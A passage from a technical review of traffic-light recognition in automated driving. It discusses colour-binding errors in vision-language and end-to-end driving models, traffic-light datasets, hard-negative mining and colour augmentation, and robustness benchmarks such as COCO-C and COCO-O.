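The pipelines described so far keep a light's position, colour and relevance as separate values that engineers can check, but newer driving systems often do not. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. An end-to-end driving model takes camera images and outputs a trajectory, the positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. Some models do both, writing out their reasoning before they output the trajectory.

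Neither a text answer nor a planned trajectory has to show where in the image a colour came from. An engineer can see the mistake when a detector draws a "red light" box around a jacket, but when a language model writes that the light is red, the answer may be based on the lamp, a jacket, or a guess from the queue of cars. A trajectory that ends at the stop line is even less informative because it doesn't include a reason for stopping.

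### Attribute binding

Attribute binding means assigning a property, such as a colour, to the right object. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) borrows the idea from psychology. People who cannot attend to each shape in turn may perceive a red circle and a blue square as a blue circle and a red square. This error differs from reporting an object that is not in the image, because the colour and the object are both present.

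Suppose a photograph shows a person in a red jacket beside a green traffic light, and a model has to name the colour of the light. The answer "red" suggests that the model gave the jacket's colour to the light, although it could also have misread the lamp. The answer "green" does not prove correct binding, because a model that always answers "green" would be right too. Changing the two colours separately tells these cases apart:

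| Jacket | Light | Model that reads the lamp | Model that copies the jacket | Model that always guesses green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Green | Red | Green |
| Red | Red | Red | Red | Green |
| Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Green | Red | Red | Green | Green |

The copying model and the guessing model each get two of the four right, so their accuracy is the same despite their different faults.

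In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured such errors in 524 photographs, each containing three to six objects of the same kind, such as cars, umbrellas or people. The test has 9,580 questions, such as what colour the leftmost car is or, for people, what colour their upper clothing is. An error counts as misbinding if the wrong answer fits another object in the group. Gemini 3.5 Flash made this error on 5.79% of all questions and Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.31%, while five open models averaged 19.84%. Both commercial models answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so misbinding made up a substantial part of their errors, but not all of them.

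Some of these cases may be coincidences. If a model misreads a blue car as grey and the group includes a grey car, the error counts as misbinding. Xu and colleagues argue that the errors are not random, because about 81% of the misbound answers came from an object directly next to the right one. However, picking one of the other objects at random would select a neighbour a little over 60% of the time, because most groups have only three members. Neighbours seem to interfere, but less than the 81% suggests.

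These rates don't transfer directly to the jacket and the traffic light. A jacket looks nothing like a lamp, so the two may be easier to tell apart than two cars. But Xu and colleagues removed tiny objects from their photographs, and a distant traffic light is tiny. The error also occurs with actions. In *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test with video clips, most models chose the wrong person's action more often than random guessing among the wrong answers would explain.

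Open-vocabulary detectors fall between ordinary detectors and language models. They return boxes but take the class as text, so a user can search for a "green traffic light" without retraining the detector. A binding error would appear as a box around the wrong object, for instance a red light next to someone in a green coat. Many of these detectors build on contrastive models, which learn from captioned pictures to give matching images and texts similar numerical representations. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compared how 162 contrastive models and people match 100 words to colours, and found that more training data did not by itself ensure humanlike colour perception. Matching words to colours does not test binding, which would require photographs with several coloured objects and a count of the boxes drawn around the wrong one.

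### Colour perception in ColorBench

*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 vision-language models on 11 tasks with 5,814 questions. In the three perception tasks, the model names a colour, gives its numerical code, or finds the object of a given colour. Seven tasks require some reasoning, such as comparing colours, counting them, or reading digits hidden in coloured dots. The last tests robustness to recolouring. The table gives accuracy in per cent on four of the tasks. The best results include runs in which the model reasoned step by step before answering.

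| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2 Flash | Best result | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a colour | 76.3 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Finding an object of a given colour | 80.5 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| Counting objects of a given colour | 29.1 | 34.9 | 50.5 | 81.3 |
| Reading text hidden in dots | 58.6 | 49.6 | 66.8 | 94.0 |

The best models found a single coloured object about as well as people did. They were much worse at counting such objects, which requires a separate decision about the colour of each one. Part of that gap may come from poor counting rather than poor binding.

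For the recolouring test, Liang and colleagues made nine versions of each of 493 photographs. They shifted the hue of the whole image, the object asked about or the largest unrelated area by a quarter, half or three quarters of the colour circle. The correct answers did not depend on colour. A model passed a photograph only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. InternVL2.5-78B passed 86.2% of the photographs, Gemini 2 Flash 70.7%, and GPT-4o 46.2%, or 69.9% with step-by-step reasoning.

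Occasional errors unrelated to colour could explain much of GPT-4o's low score, even if recolouring rarely changed its answer. A model that answered each version correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 46% of the photographs.

The test also rewards models for ignoring colour, so a model that used no colour at all could pass every photograph. With a traffic light, a change from red to green has to change the answer, and a good score on this test does not show that it would. (The models do use colour. When Liang and colleagues converted the images for the other tasks to greyscale, accuracy fell on most of them.)

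The models in *ColorBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. The misbinding rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash shows that colour errors still occurred in August 2026, but the two tests are too different to measure how much models have improved.

### Default answers and degraded images

When a colour is hard to read, a model may fall back on a default answer. *ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed nine models from 2024 numbers hidden in coloured dots and asked whether the image contained a particular number. Qwen2-VL-72B almost always said "yes", confirming 96.6% of the correct numbers but rejecting only 7.6% of the wrong ones. Claude 3 Haiku almost always said "no", rejecting 99.8% of the wrong numbers but confirming only 0.8% of the correct ones. Without the background dots, the Qwen model confirmed 98.0% of the correct numbers and rejected 96.0% of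 the wrong ones, so its bias towards "yes" appeared only when the number was hard to make out. If a driving test only asked whether green lights were green, a model with this bias would get nearly full marks on lights it could not read.

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, looked for similar failures in street scenes. They darkened, blurred or partly covered photographs from the Cityscapes dataset, applying each effect at three strengths. They then tested which objects CLIP, SigLIP and Qwen2-VL reported, and whether the models judged it safe to keep driving. They conclude that moderate degradation leads to severe failures, such as invented objects and missed pedestrians or signs.

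Their results support this only in part, because the models already did badly on clear photographs. CLIP left out at least one safety-critical kind of object in 94% of the clear images and 94% of the darkest ones. When a black rectangle covered a quarter of the image, the rate fell to 84%, which is strange if the answers reflect what is visible. CLIP and SigLIP also had to choose a fixed number of top-ranked objects, so some objects may have been left out only because the list was too short.

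The safety judgements are also hard to interpret. CLIP was wrong about 58% of the clear images, 78% of the darkest and 24% of those with medium blur. Qwen2-VL was scored as wrong on all the clear images, mainly because Cheng and Li counted answers without a usable yes or no as errors, and only 4% of its answers contained one. All the omission rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with a sample of about 50 images per condition. With so few images, a rate of 58% would be uncertain by about 14 points either way.

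One of their illustrations, in which cyclists cross in front of the car at a red light, is more informative about traffic lights. A model from the GPT family mentioned the red light in its descriptions at every level of darkness and blur. It may have read the lamp or inferred the colour from the cyclists. When a rectangle covered the centre of the image, the model still described the cyclists but no longer mentioned a red light, and it described the safety of driving on as uncertain. This suggests that it had been reading the lamp, but this is only one scene. Painting over just the lamp in many scenes, or leaving out the image altogether, would show how often a model names a colour that is not visible.

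### Written reasoning and the driven path

A driving model may describe a traffic light correctly and still not act on that description. *VLADriveBench* tests for this by replacing the model's written reasoning with other text while keeping the camera images the same.

In the model ORION, a text that had originally accompanied braking shortened the predicted path by 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the text's meaning apparently did not influence the path. Another model, Alpamayo v1.5, did respond to meaning. On an empty road, a text about a car ahead reduced the distance driven in 5.9 seconds by 20.1 metres. This probably overstates the normal effect, because the test used a simulator and Alpamayo had trained on real roads.

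At 10 to 20 metres from a red light, ORION mentioned the light in its text every time, while Alpamayo v1.5 did so only about half the time. But ORION often named the wrong colour, whereas the Alpamayo models named it correctly in more than 80% of cases in most conditions. Correcting the colour in the text could make Alpamayo drive better, but there is little reason to expect this of ORION.

### Adding a separate traffic-light module

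Schmidt and colleagues tried to improve two language-based driving models, LMDrive and BEVDriver, by using a separate module to tell them the colour of traffic lights. The module finds the lights with an ordinary detector, applies the majority rule and three-frame smoothing described earlier, and turns the result into a fixed sentence, such as an instruction to stop for a red light, which it adds to the driving model's text input. A second module does the same for signs.

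They tested each combination three times on simulated routes in eight towns. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation.

| Modules | LMDrive: score | LMDrive: red-light violations | BEVDriver: score | BEVDriver: red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.38 | 5.86 | 44.70 | 3.74 |
| Lights | 46.08 | 5.11 | 48.69 | 1.34 |
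| Signs | 43.38 | 5.78 | 46.39 | 3.46 |
| Lights and signs | 42.57 | 4.22 | 48.12 | 1.65 |

The lights module reduced BEVDriver's red-light violations by 64% but LMDrive's by only 13%, probably because LMDrive did not reliably act on the sentence. A text instruction is only one of several inputs, and nothing forces the driver to follow it, whereas a conventional planner can treat a red light as a fixed rule. Missed lights are unlikely to explain the difference, because both drivers used the same detector and it was almost perfect on a small set of simulated images. The majority rule may have picked the wrong light at some junctions, but this should have affected both drivers.

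With both modules, LMDrive ran fewer red lights than with the lights module alone, but its driving score was 3.5 points lower. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the additional sentences were redundant or contradictory. Chance may also have contributed, since each result is an average of only three runs and both drivers' performance is known to vary with the graphics processor.

Only part of the improvement came from detecting the lights. When Schmidt and colleagues removed the majority rule and the smoothing, LMDrive's score with the lights module fell to 42.46, so these two steps accounted for 3.6 of the 5.7 points gained. For BEVDriver, they accounted for 1.7 of the 4.0 points.

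### Causal confusion

Many end-to-end models learn by imitating recorded human drivers. Causal confusion occurs when such a model learns to react to something that accompanies the driver's reason for acting instead of the reason itself. For example, the car ahead usually stops at a red light, so a model may learn to stop for that car instead of the light. Another common illustration uses a dashboard lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A model that can see the lamp predicts braking very well in the recordings, but in a real car it may never start to brake, because the lamp comes on only after braking has begun.

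Ordinary training may hardly penalise a model that ignores traffic lights and copies the car ahead. Suppose a training set of 100,000 frames includes 1,000 in which the driver brakes for a red light, and a car ahead is also braking in 800 of them. Such a model gets the other 200 frames wrong. If it makes no other errors, it is right in 99.8% of all frames, but it would run every red light that it reached first.

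Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some related evidence in *LightEMMA*. They tested 15 current general-purpose vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 3,908 frames from real drives. Each model received one front-camera image and the car's speed and path curvature over the previous three seconds. It described the scene, chose an action, and then gave speeds and curvatures for the next three seconds.

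Newer models were not consistently better. The average distance between predicted and actual positions rose from 1.07 metres with GPT-4o to 1.17 with GPT-5.2, and from 1.08 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.44 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fastest model took 4.5 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 60 metres.

One frequent error resembles the dashboard-lamp example of causal confusion. Just after the car had completed a right turn, many models predicted another sharp one, although the road ahead was straight. The recent past is usually a good guide to the next few seconds, and the models relied on it even when the image contradicted it. The error is not causal confusion in the strict sense, because Qiao and colleagues did not train the models to imitate drivers.

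Qiao and colleagues also describe several scenes with traffic lights. In one, the car approaches a red light with a stopped vehicle in front of it. Some models predicted very abrupt braking, while others predicted driving through the junction as if neither the light nor the vehicle were there. The models that braked may have reacted to either the light or the vehicle. In another scene, the light has just turned green but the vehicle ahead is still standing. Some models waited, and others accelerated towards it. Those that accelerated followed the light and ignored the vehicle, which is the reverse of the expected error of following the vehicle and ignoring the light. However, these are single scenes, and Qiao and colleagues do not count how many models reacted in each way.

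A test for causal confusion needs the same red light with and without a car ahead. If a model stops only when the car is there, it has not learned to obey the light. *VLADriveBench* includes red lights without another vehicle in the way, but its scores measure the written reasoning and its link to the path, so they do not show whether a model has this problem. The gain from the lights module suggests that BEVDriver had made too little use of the lights, but the cause could be causal confusion or an image encoder that lost small lamps.

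### World knowledge and implausible signals

Schmidt and colleagues repeat a common argument for language-based driving models, that their broad knowledge of the world can help in rare situations. This knowledge could plausibly prevent some of the mistakes that drivers have filmed. A model that recognises a truck loaded with traffic lights, or a stop sign in an advertisement, has the information it needs to disregard them. An example from Qiao and colleagues also supports the argument. An ordinary traffic light detector has no class for a police officer directing traffic, but when an officer was doing so at a construction site, a model proposed slowing down and being ready to stop at the officer's instruction.

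The same knowledge can also cause errors. A model that has learned that road workers hold up stop signs may be more likely to stop for the man in the stop-sign T-shirt. Broad knowledge also acts as a prior, so the model may reject a real light in an unusual place, as described earlier.

Some models also generate text about things that are not there. In the pedestrian scenes of *VLADriveBench*, absent objects appeared in ORION's text in 60% to 72% of cases, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Alpamayo v1.5 failed to complete a clear suburban route in all four attempts, and its text described nonexistent speed bumps and animals. When the testers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the model completed the route every time. The unfamiliar simulator may have caused many of these errors, although broad knowledge is supposed to help models handle unfamiliar scenes.

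The claim that knowledge helps models reject implausible signals is therefore supported only by a plausible argument and a few examples. The evidence that models answer from defaults or expectations includes measurements, but most were made with older models or in simulators, and few involve traffic lights. A fair test would pair each implausible signal with a real one in an equally unusual setting, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck and a temporary light on a trailer at roadworks. A model that rejected everything unusual would correctly ignore the lights on the truck but would also ignore the temporary light when it was red.

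## Datasets and training that separate colour from context

If every red lamp in the training images hangs above a junction and every red jacket is on the pavement, a detector can tell them apart by position alone and make no mistakes in training. Training it to recognise the lamp itself requires images in which colour and context cues conflict. Most public datasets consist of ordinary drives, which provide few such images.

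### The main datasets

Much of the published work uses LISA and the Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset (BSTLD), both recorded in the United States, or DriveU, recorded in 11 German cities. HDTLR is a smaller private dataset from Karlsruhe, and Polley and colleagues recorded ATLAS for the framework of the same name. The table combines figures from Pavlitska and colleagues, *Fool the Stoplight*, and the two papers by Polley and colleagues.

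| Dataset | Images | Classes | Lights per image | Typical light (pixels) | Class for unlit lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 43,007 | 7 | 3.0 | 35 × 56 | No |
| BSTLD | 13,427 | 15 (4 in the test set) | 1.9 | 11 × 23 | Yes |
| HDTLR | 5,286 | 16 | 2.2 | 20 × 55 | No |
| DriveU | 40,979 | 20 in common use | 7.0 | 16 × 51 | Yes |
| ATLAS | 33,044 | 25 | 2.2 | mostly 4 wide | Yes |

The sizes, except for ATLAS, are averages, which a few large lights can raise. BSTLD's median width is 8.6 pixels, according to *Multimodal Interaction-aware Motion Prediction for Autonomous Street Crossing* (2018). Scores from different datasets are also hard to compare. In *TLD-READY*, Polley and colleagues trained one detector design, YOLOv8m, on each dataset in turn, and it reached 0.99 mAP on HDTLR and 0.58 on DriveU. They attribute the high scores on HDTLR to a small test set with lights close to the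 car.

DriveU also labels relevance. *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss* (2023) explains that a relevant light is one that matters for the vehicle's planned route. Annotators judged this by eye, according to *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019). The label may therefore be wrong where the image does not show which lane a light controls. Cityscapes TL++, another German dataset, has a yes-or-no label for relevance, and the 2023 paper's LAVA dataset was the first to label relevance for American lights.

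None of the five datasets has a class for lookalikes. The description of BSTLD reproduced in V7's *Dataset for vision-based traffic light detection* lists confusable parts of the image among the typical difficulties, but all of the dataset's classes are for real lights. Training still penalises a detector for reporting a shop sign as a light, but an evaluator can't count errors on shop signs and brake lamps separately without going through the images again.

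Datasets in other fields include far more images without the target. In GAPs, a German collection of road damage photographs described in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, about 90% of the image patches show intact road. The 2,000-image test set of CCTSDB2021, a Chinese sign dataset, also includes negative samples, according to *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026).

Two driving datasets from 2026 describe lights in more detail, though both aim at reasoning about whole scenes. *CASCADE* (2026) records the colour, arrow shape and mode (fixed, flashing or off) of each signal head. For yellow lights, it also records whether the light is on the car's path and whether the car could have cleared the junction safely. The dataset by Bao and colleagues is much larger, with 416,119 frames, but annotators marked at most five elements per frame that mattered for driving. Developers can't treat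 everything outside the boxes as background, because it may include real lights that were unimportant for driving. The red and green labels came from a colour rule, so if a distorted hue makes the rule label a red lamp as green, a network that correctly reads the state from the lamp's position counts as wrong.

### What a detector can learn by accident

Height in the frame is the easiest shortcut. When the camera is level, a light mounted higher than the camera appears above the horizon at every distance, so the lower half of the image contains almost no lights. The BSTLD detector was trained on random 448 × 448 crops, which weakens this cue because a light can appear anywhere in the crop, although the crops still contain the pole, the sky and the neighbouring lights.

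A detector can also learn particular streets. In *Evaluating State-of-the-art Object Detector on Challenging Traffic Light Data*, Jensen, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2017) trained YOLOv2 detectors on LISA's 14,025 daytime training frames and tested them on a separate LISA sequence. The area under the precision-recall curve was 58.3%. After they added 6,894 frames from a second test sequence, the best detector reached 90.49%. Adding 11,179 frames from Paris instead helped much less, so the number of images can't explain the gain. The lower resolution of the Paris images and the different look of French lights may account for part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the close match between the two LISA sequences. Jensen and colleagues had expected the best result from the training set that looked most like the test set.

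How annotators treat unlit lamps affects how much a detector relies on colour. During training, everything outside a labelled box counts as background. In HDTLR, this includes a dark housing on its pole, but the same housing with one lamp on is labelled as a traffic light, so the detector can only tell them apart by the glow. In DriveU, the housing alone is enough for a detection. Like HDTLR, Wu and colleagues left unlit lamps out of their training labels, but in their test data they labelled the dark phase of a flashing arrow as part of the flashing state, because they expected the tracking step after detection to fill the gaps in detection.

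Dropping a class from the labels also turns its objects into negatives. *TLD-READY* trained its DriveU detectors without labels for pedestrian, cyclist and tram lights, which remained in the images as background. These are probably the best hard negatives in any traffic light dataset, because they are real lamps in the right colours at real junctions. But they can also teach a detector to ignore small or partly hidden vehicle lights that look like them. Polley and colleagues also discarded the labels for lights with an "unknown" state, so the detectors may have learned to treat blurred lights as background.

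Careful annotation can encourage a detector to guess from context. ATLAS annotators start labelling a light when its state becomes recognisable, usually at 2 to 4 pixels wide. At that size the arrow is often unreadable, so Polley and colleagues identified it from later frames or from Google Street View. These labels are correct, but a detector that can't read the arrow from the lamp's pixels has to infer it from the lane layout or the neighbouring lights, or by recognising the junction.

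### Images in which the cues disagree

Hard negatives are the most direct remedy for false positives. For traffic lights, they include brake lamps, flags, red and green clothing, shop signs, and reflections of signals in windows and wet roads. Datasets of vehicle lights could supply the brake lamps. *Patterns of Vehicle Lights* (2023) describes such datasets but notes that they take a lot of manual work, because annotators have to mark every lamp.

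A developer can also use the current detector to find its own hard negatives. Polley and colleagues recorded far more footage for ATLAS than they needed and added images in which their detector had reported a false light, missed a real one or misread an arrow. This method finds errors that nobody would think of in advance. It finds errors caused by clothing only if the footage includes pedestrians whose clothes could be mistaken for a light. ATLAS also blurs people for privacy, which may remove some of the detail that distinguishes a jacket from a lamp.

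Reducing false negatives requires training examples of real lights in unusual places, such as temporary lights on trailers, lights low beside the road, and lights in front of brick walls or trees. Adding hard negatives without these examples could make misses more common. For example, a detector that learns to reject every red spot without a visible housing will also reject a real light at night if darkness hides its housing.

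Counterfactual pairs change one factor at a time. In the 2018 street-crossing study, the team masked out traffic lights so that each image with N unobstructed lights produced N + 1 versions, including one with no light. A classifier could then learn what a junction without a light looks like, but it could also learn that a mask means "no light". If each of the other N versions kept one light and masked the rest, masks also appeared in images with lights, which would weaken that shortcut. But an image with a single light would still have a mask only in the version without it.

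A camera in a car waiting at a red light can record pairs that need no editing. The frames before and after the light changes show the same junction, queue and weather, with a different lamp lit. Dataset makers often discard such frames as repetitive. ATLAS has few images from a stationary car, but it includes every image with a yellow or red-yellow light, so it should contain some of these changes. Training on these pairs would teach a detector to rely on the lamp instead of the queue, but the pairs can't separate hue from the position of the lit lamp, because both change together.

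### A factorial example

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors. Two objects (lamp or jacket), three colours (red, green or grey) and two places (where a signal would hang at a junction, or on the pavement) give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, called cells. In an ordinary training set, most of the examples that fit these cells are coloured lamps in the signal position and jackets on the pavement.

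The table gives invented error rates in per cent. An error is a miss for a lamp and a false positive for a jacket. Grey lamps are unlit.

| | Signal position | Pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 4 | 24 |
| Green lamp | 6 | 26 |
| Grey lamp | 20 | 70 |
| Red jacket | 18 | 4 |
| Green jacket | 10 | 2 |
| Grey jacket | 2 | 1 |

Changing a jacket from grey to red adds 16 points in the signal position (18 − 2) and 3 points on the pavement (4 − 1). The average effect of red is therefore 9.5 points. Moving a jacket from the pavement to the signal position adds 14 points if it is red and 1 point if it is grey, so the average effect of place is 7.5 points. The interaction is the difference between the two colour effects, 16 − 3 = 13 points. It means that the detector rarely mistakes a jacket for a light because of its colour or its place alone, but often does so when both fit. The averages hide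 this. (Green adds 8 points in the signal position, half as much as red, so the problem is not limited to red.)

For lamps, turning off the red light adds 16 points in the signal position and 46 on the pavement, an average of 31. Moving the lamp to the pavement adds 20 points if it is red and 50 if it is unlit, an average of 35. The interaction is 30 points. The detector can usually find a lamp when one of the two cues is missing, but it fails when both are.

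Colour and context can interact in percentage points even if a detector treats them as independent evidence, because under Bayes' rule independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. The odds of missing a red lamp in the signal position are 4:96. Turning the lamp off multiplies them by 6, and moving it to the pavement multiplies them by about 7.6. Together these predict a miss rate of about 65%, close to the 70% in the table, so the lamp figures need no further explanation. The same calculation for the red jacket in the signal position predicts about 8% false positives, but the table has 18%. The detector has apparently learned "red object above a junction" as a separate pattern. Training on more red objects in that position should help, but adding more jackets on the pavement would do little.

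Such a test needs many images. With 100 independent images per cell, the jacket interaction of 13 points has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. With 400 per cell, or 4,800 in total, the margin falls to about 4.5 points. Using the same jackets in every cell would probably reduce it further, because differences between jackets would cancel out.

### Mining hard examples

Hard-example mining automatically finds difficult image regions during training. The program calculates the error for many regions of each image, then updates the network only from those with the largest errors. Pavlitska and colleagues report that one team, using a private Chinese dataset, gained 2 to 3 points of mAP this way. The method picks out difficult real lights as well as lookalikes, so the gain may not come from hard negatives.

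Missing labels make mining risky. Polley and colleagues found that many lights in LISA have no label, so the program counts a correct detection of one as a large false-positive error. Suppose 10,000 background regions include 10 unlabelled lights and 90 convincing lookalikes. In a random sample, about 0.1% of the regions would be real lights. If the program instead keeps the 100 regions with the largest errors, 10% of them could be real lights, and the detector would learn to ignore real lights. Someone has to check the mined regions before they are used for training.

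Polley and colleagues trained four detectors on DriveU alone and on DriveU plus ATLAS, a dataset built partly from a detector's own errors. The table shows the gain, with mAP50 before and after adding ATLAS.

| Detector | Tested on DriveU | Tested on ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.53 → 0.70 |
| YOLOv9e | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.71 |
| YOLOv10x | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.49 → 0.71 |
| YOLO11x | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.53 → 0.72 |

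No detector's score on DriveU fell by more than 3 points, and YOLO11x's rose. It is unclear how much of the gain on ATLAS came from the mined images, because the new data also added rain, two more camera views and five classes that DriveU lacks. A detector scores zero on a class it has never seen. If all 25 classes appear in the test, a score of 0.53 corresponds to about 0.66 on the 20 known ones, so the new classes could account for more than half of the gain.

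An earlier result from *TLD-READY* has the same weakness. A detector trained on DriveU reached 0.28 mAP on images from Karlsruhe, and training on 9,000 local images raised this to 0.959. The new test images came from a separate drive in another season but the same city, and they included arrow types new to the detector. Polley and colleagues had noticed many false positives on these drives, especially where no traffic light was in view, but they did not publish a before-and-after count in either paper.

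### New backgrounds and changed colours

Pasting lights onto new backgrounds breaks the link between a light and its surroundings. In *Deep traffic light detection by overlaying synthetic context on arbitrary natural images* (2020), Vieira de Mello, Tabelini and colleagues placed artificial traffic scenes over photographs unrelated to traffic. In *Context-aware Training Image Synthesis for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Sekizawa and Nakajima instead put artificial signs into synthetic road scenes, which keeps the context useful but also keeps its errors. Mixing the two approaches seems sensible, because a detector needs some context to find distant lights. Developers can also retrain on images made for testing, such as those from *TigAug* (2025).

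Colour augmentation randomly changes the hue, saturation or brightness of training images. It works well for cars and pedestrians, which keep their label in any colour, but changing the hue of a traffic light can make its label wrong. On the 0–180 hue scale used earlier, the example red lamp had a hue of 1.5 and the yellow lamp 17. A shift of 16 steps therefore makes the red lamp look yellow while its label stays "red", and a shift of 60 makes it look green. If the shifts cover the whole colour circle, hue no longer predicts the state, and the network can learn the state only from the position of the lit lamp.

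Changes in brightness are safer, as long as they don't clip the lamp to white. A developer can also shift the hue only outside the labelled lights, so that jackets, cars and shop fronts appear in many colours while each lamp keeps its own. This should weaken the link between red objects and the traffic light class without making any labels wrong. To change a lamp's colour, the program also has to move the lit spot within the housing and update the label. Mirroring an image can also require a label change, because it turns a left arrow into a right arrow.

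### Networks with built-in colour rules

A colour-invariant network gives the same output whatever the hue. The simplest version converts the image to greyscale first. Such a network could find the housing of a traffic light but would have to infer the state from the lamp's position. This approach makes sense only for detection, with a second network determining the state from the colour image. Results from the retrained greyscale detectors in HiRISE suggest that removing colour may reduce detection accuracy only slightly, although the objects there were not traffic lights.

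A colour-equivariant network keeps track of hue by applying the same filter several times, each time with its colours rotated by a fixed step around the colour circle. With steps of 60 on the 0–180 hue scale, a red lamp produces the strongest response in one copy and a green lamp in the next. The size of the largest response indicates whether there is a lamp, and the copy that produced it indicates the colour. The network can therefore learn the shape of a lamp from red and green examples together. Yellow, at about 30, falls between two copies, so traffic lights would need at least six copies in steps of 30, and roughly six times the computation in the layers that use them. The approach suits the problem in theory, but there seem to be no published measurements for traffic lights. It would not prevent false positives by itself, since a round red badge on a jacket has the same shape as a lamp.

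*A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* uses colour masks that emphasise the target hue. This is reasonable for blue lights because few other things on a road are bright blue, but masks for red would also emphasise brake lamps.

### Recognising single lamps

Detectors that look for individual lamps handle regional differences in housings better. In *A Two-Stage Framework for Diverse Traffic Light Recognition*, the first stage is designed to miss very few signals. If annotators also mark the unlit lamps, a single three-lamp housing provides one lit example and two dark ones against the same background.

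A red disc without its housing looks much like a brake lamp, so the second stage has to reject more false candidates. The detector also can no longer use the lamp's position in the housing as a backup cue to the light's state.

*Extending Traffic Light Recognition* combines the two approaches. Its method takes lights that another detector has found, identifies the lit lamps, and can reject false detections. It classified the state correctly in 96.7% of cases, the arrow or other symbol in 92.8%, and both in 89.9%, and took less than a millisecond per light. These rates come from cropped images, so they do not include lights that the first detector missed.

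### Do edited images teach the wrong lesson?

A detector trained on edited images can learn to recognise pasted edges instead of lights if every image with a pasted edge contains a light. In the ContextShift control, replacing the background harmed detection by itself, which suggests that detectors react to traces of editing.

However, editing by itself need not harm training. For ATLAS, Polley and colleagues trained a detector on images blurred for privacy, and it did no worse on unblurred images than a detector trained on the originals. They blurred people and number plates, which appear with and without traffic lights, so the blur did not predict the label, whereas traces of pasting would if only the lights were pasted. ContextShift's retrained detectors are closer to this case, and they found more objects in unedited photographs, so they can't have learned only the traces of editing.

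The practical solution is to edit every version in the same way. In the factorial example, this means pasting the jackets with the same program as the lamps, and cutting out the lamps in the signal position and pasting them back where they were. Suppose the detector misses 4% of untouched red lamps, 9% of those pasted back in place and 24% of those pasted onto the pavement. Editing then accounts for 5 percentage points of the increase and the move for 15, whereas comparing only the untouched lamps with those on the pavement would attribute all 20 to the move.

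A final check still requires unedited photographs. DarkZurich, a dataset of street scenes, has 201 pairs of images taken by day and by night, 151 of them in its test set. These pairs contain no traces of editing, but traffic and parked cars change between the two visits. A team could get closer to a pair that differs only in colour by hanging a red jacket and then a grey one from the same pole on a closed road, and photographing both from the same spot within a few minutes.

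## Tests with altered and unfamiliar images

A detector can score well on ordinary test images and still fail on images that differ from its training data. How to interpret the failure depends on how the images differ. Rain, fog, darkness or a new camera changes only how a street looks. In a new city or country, the context changes too, because lights hang in other places and against other backgrounds. On any street, a car may also encounter an object that resembles a signal but never appeared in training, such as a flag with round red letters. Each of these changes needs its own test, because a detector that works in heavy rain may still mistake the flag for a red light.

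In practice, changes in appearance and surroundings overlap. If a detector trained on upright lights is used in a place with horizontal ones, both the lights and their surroundings are new. Test designers can alter one thing at a time in existing photographs, or collect new photographs in which several things change at once.

### What COCO-C and COCO-O measure

COCO-C consists of damaged copies of COCO photographs. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 corruptions (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion) at five strengths each, which gives 75 versions of every photograph. The main result is the share of its accuracy that a detector keeps:

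relative performance = mean AP over the 75 versions / AP on the clean photographs

On damaged images, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 36.3 to 18.2 points, 50% of its original score. On Cityscapes street scenes damaged in the same way, it kept only 33%. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, so the loss for distant traffic lights is probably closer to the Cityscapes result.

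COCO-C tests only changes in appearance, because every object stays where it was. It is also a weak test of colour, because the one corruption aimed at colour, a change in saturation, belongs to a separate set of four corruptions that developers may use for tuning but not for the final test.

Xue and Kim, in *Granular Analysis of Pretrained Object Detectors*, shifted the hue of road scenes from KITTI. For clearly visible vehicles, Faster R-CNN's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.696 with the smallest range of hue shifts and 0.710 with the largest, whereas stronger blur cut it from 0.686 to 0.303. The small effect of hue is unsurprising for cars, which come in many colours, and is little evidence about traffic lights. The program also chose each shift at random from the range, so many images changed only slightly even with the largest range.

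Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 new images for *COCO-O* instead of altering existing ones. The images fall into six groups: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN's score fell from 37.4 points on COCO to an average of 16.4 on COCO-O, with 25.1 in bad weather and 9.8 on sketches.

Since better detectors tend to do better everywhere, Mao and colleagues also calculate what they call effective robustness:

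effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

Deformable DETR scored 18.5 on COCO-O, two points more than Faster R-CNN. But the formula predicts 20.0 from its COCO score of 44.5, so its effective robustness is −1.5, compared with −0.4 for Faster R-CNN. It did better on the unfamiliar images only because it was already the better detector on COCO.

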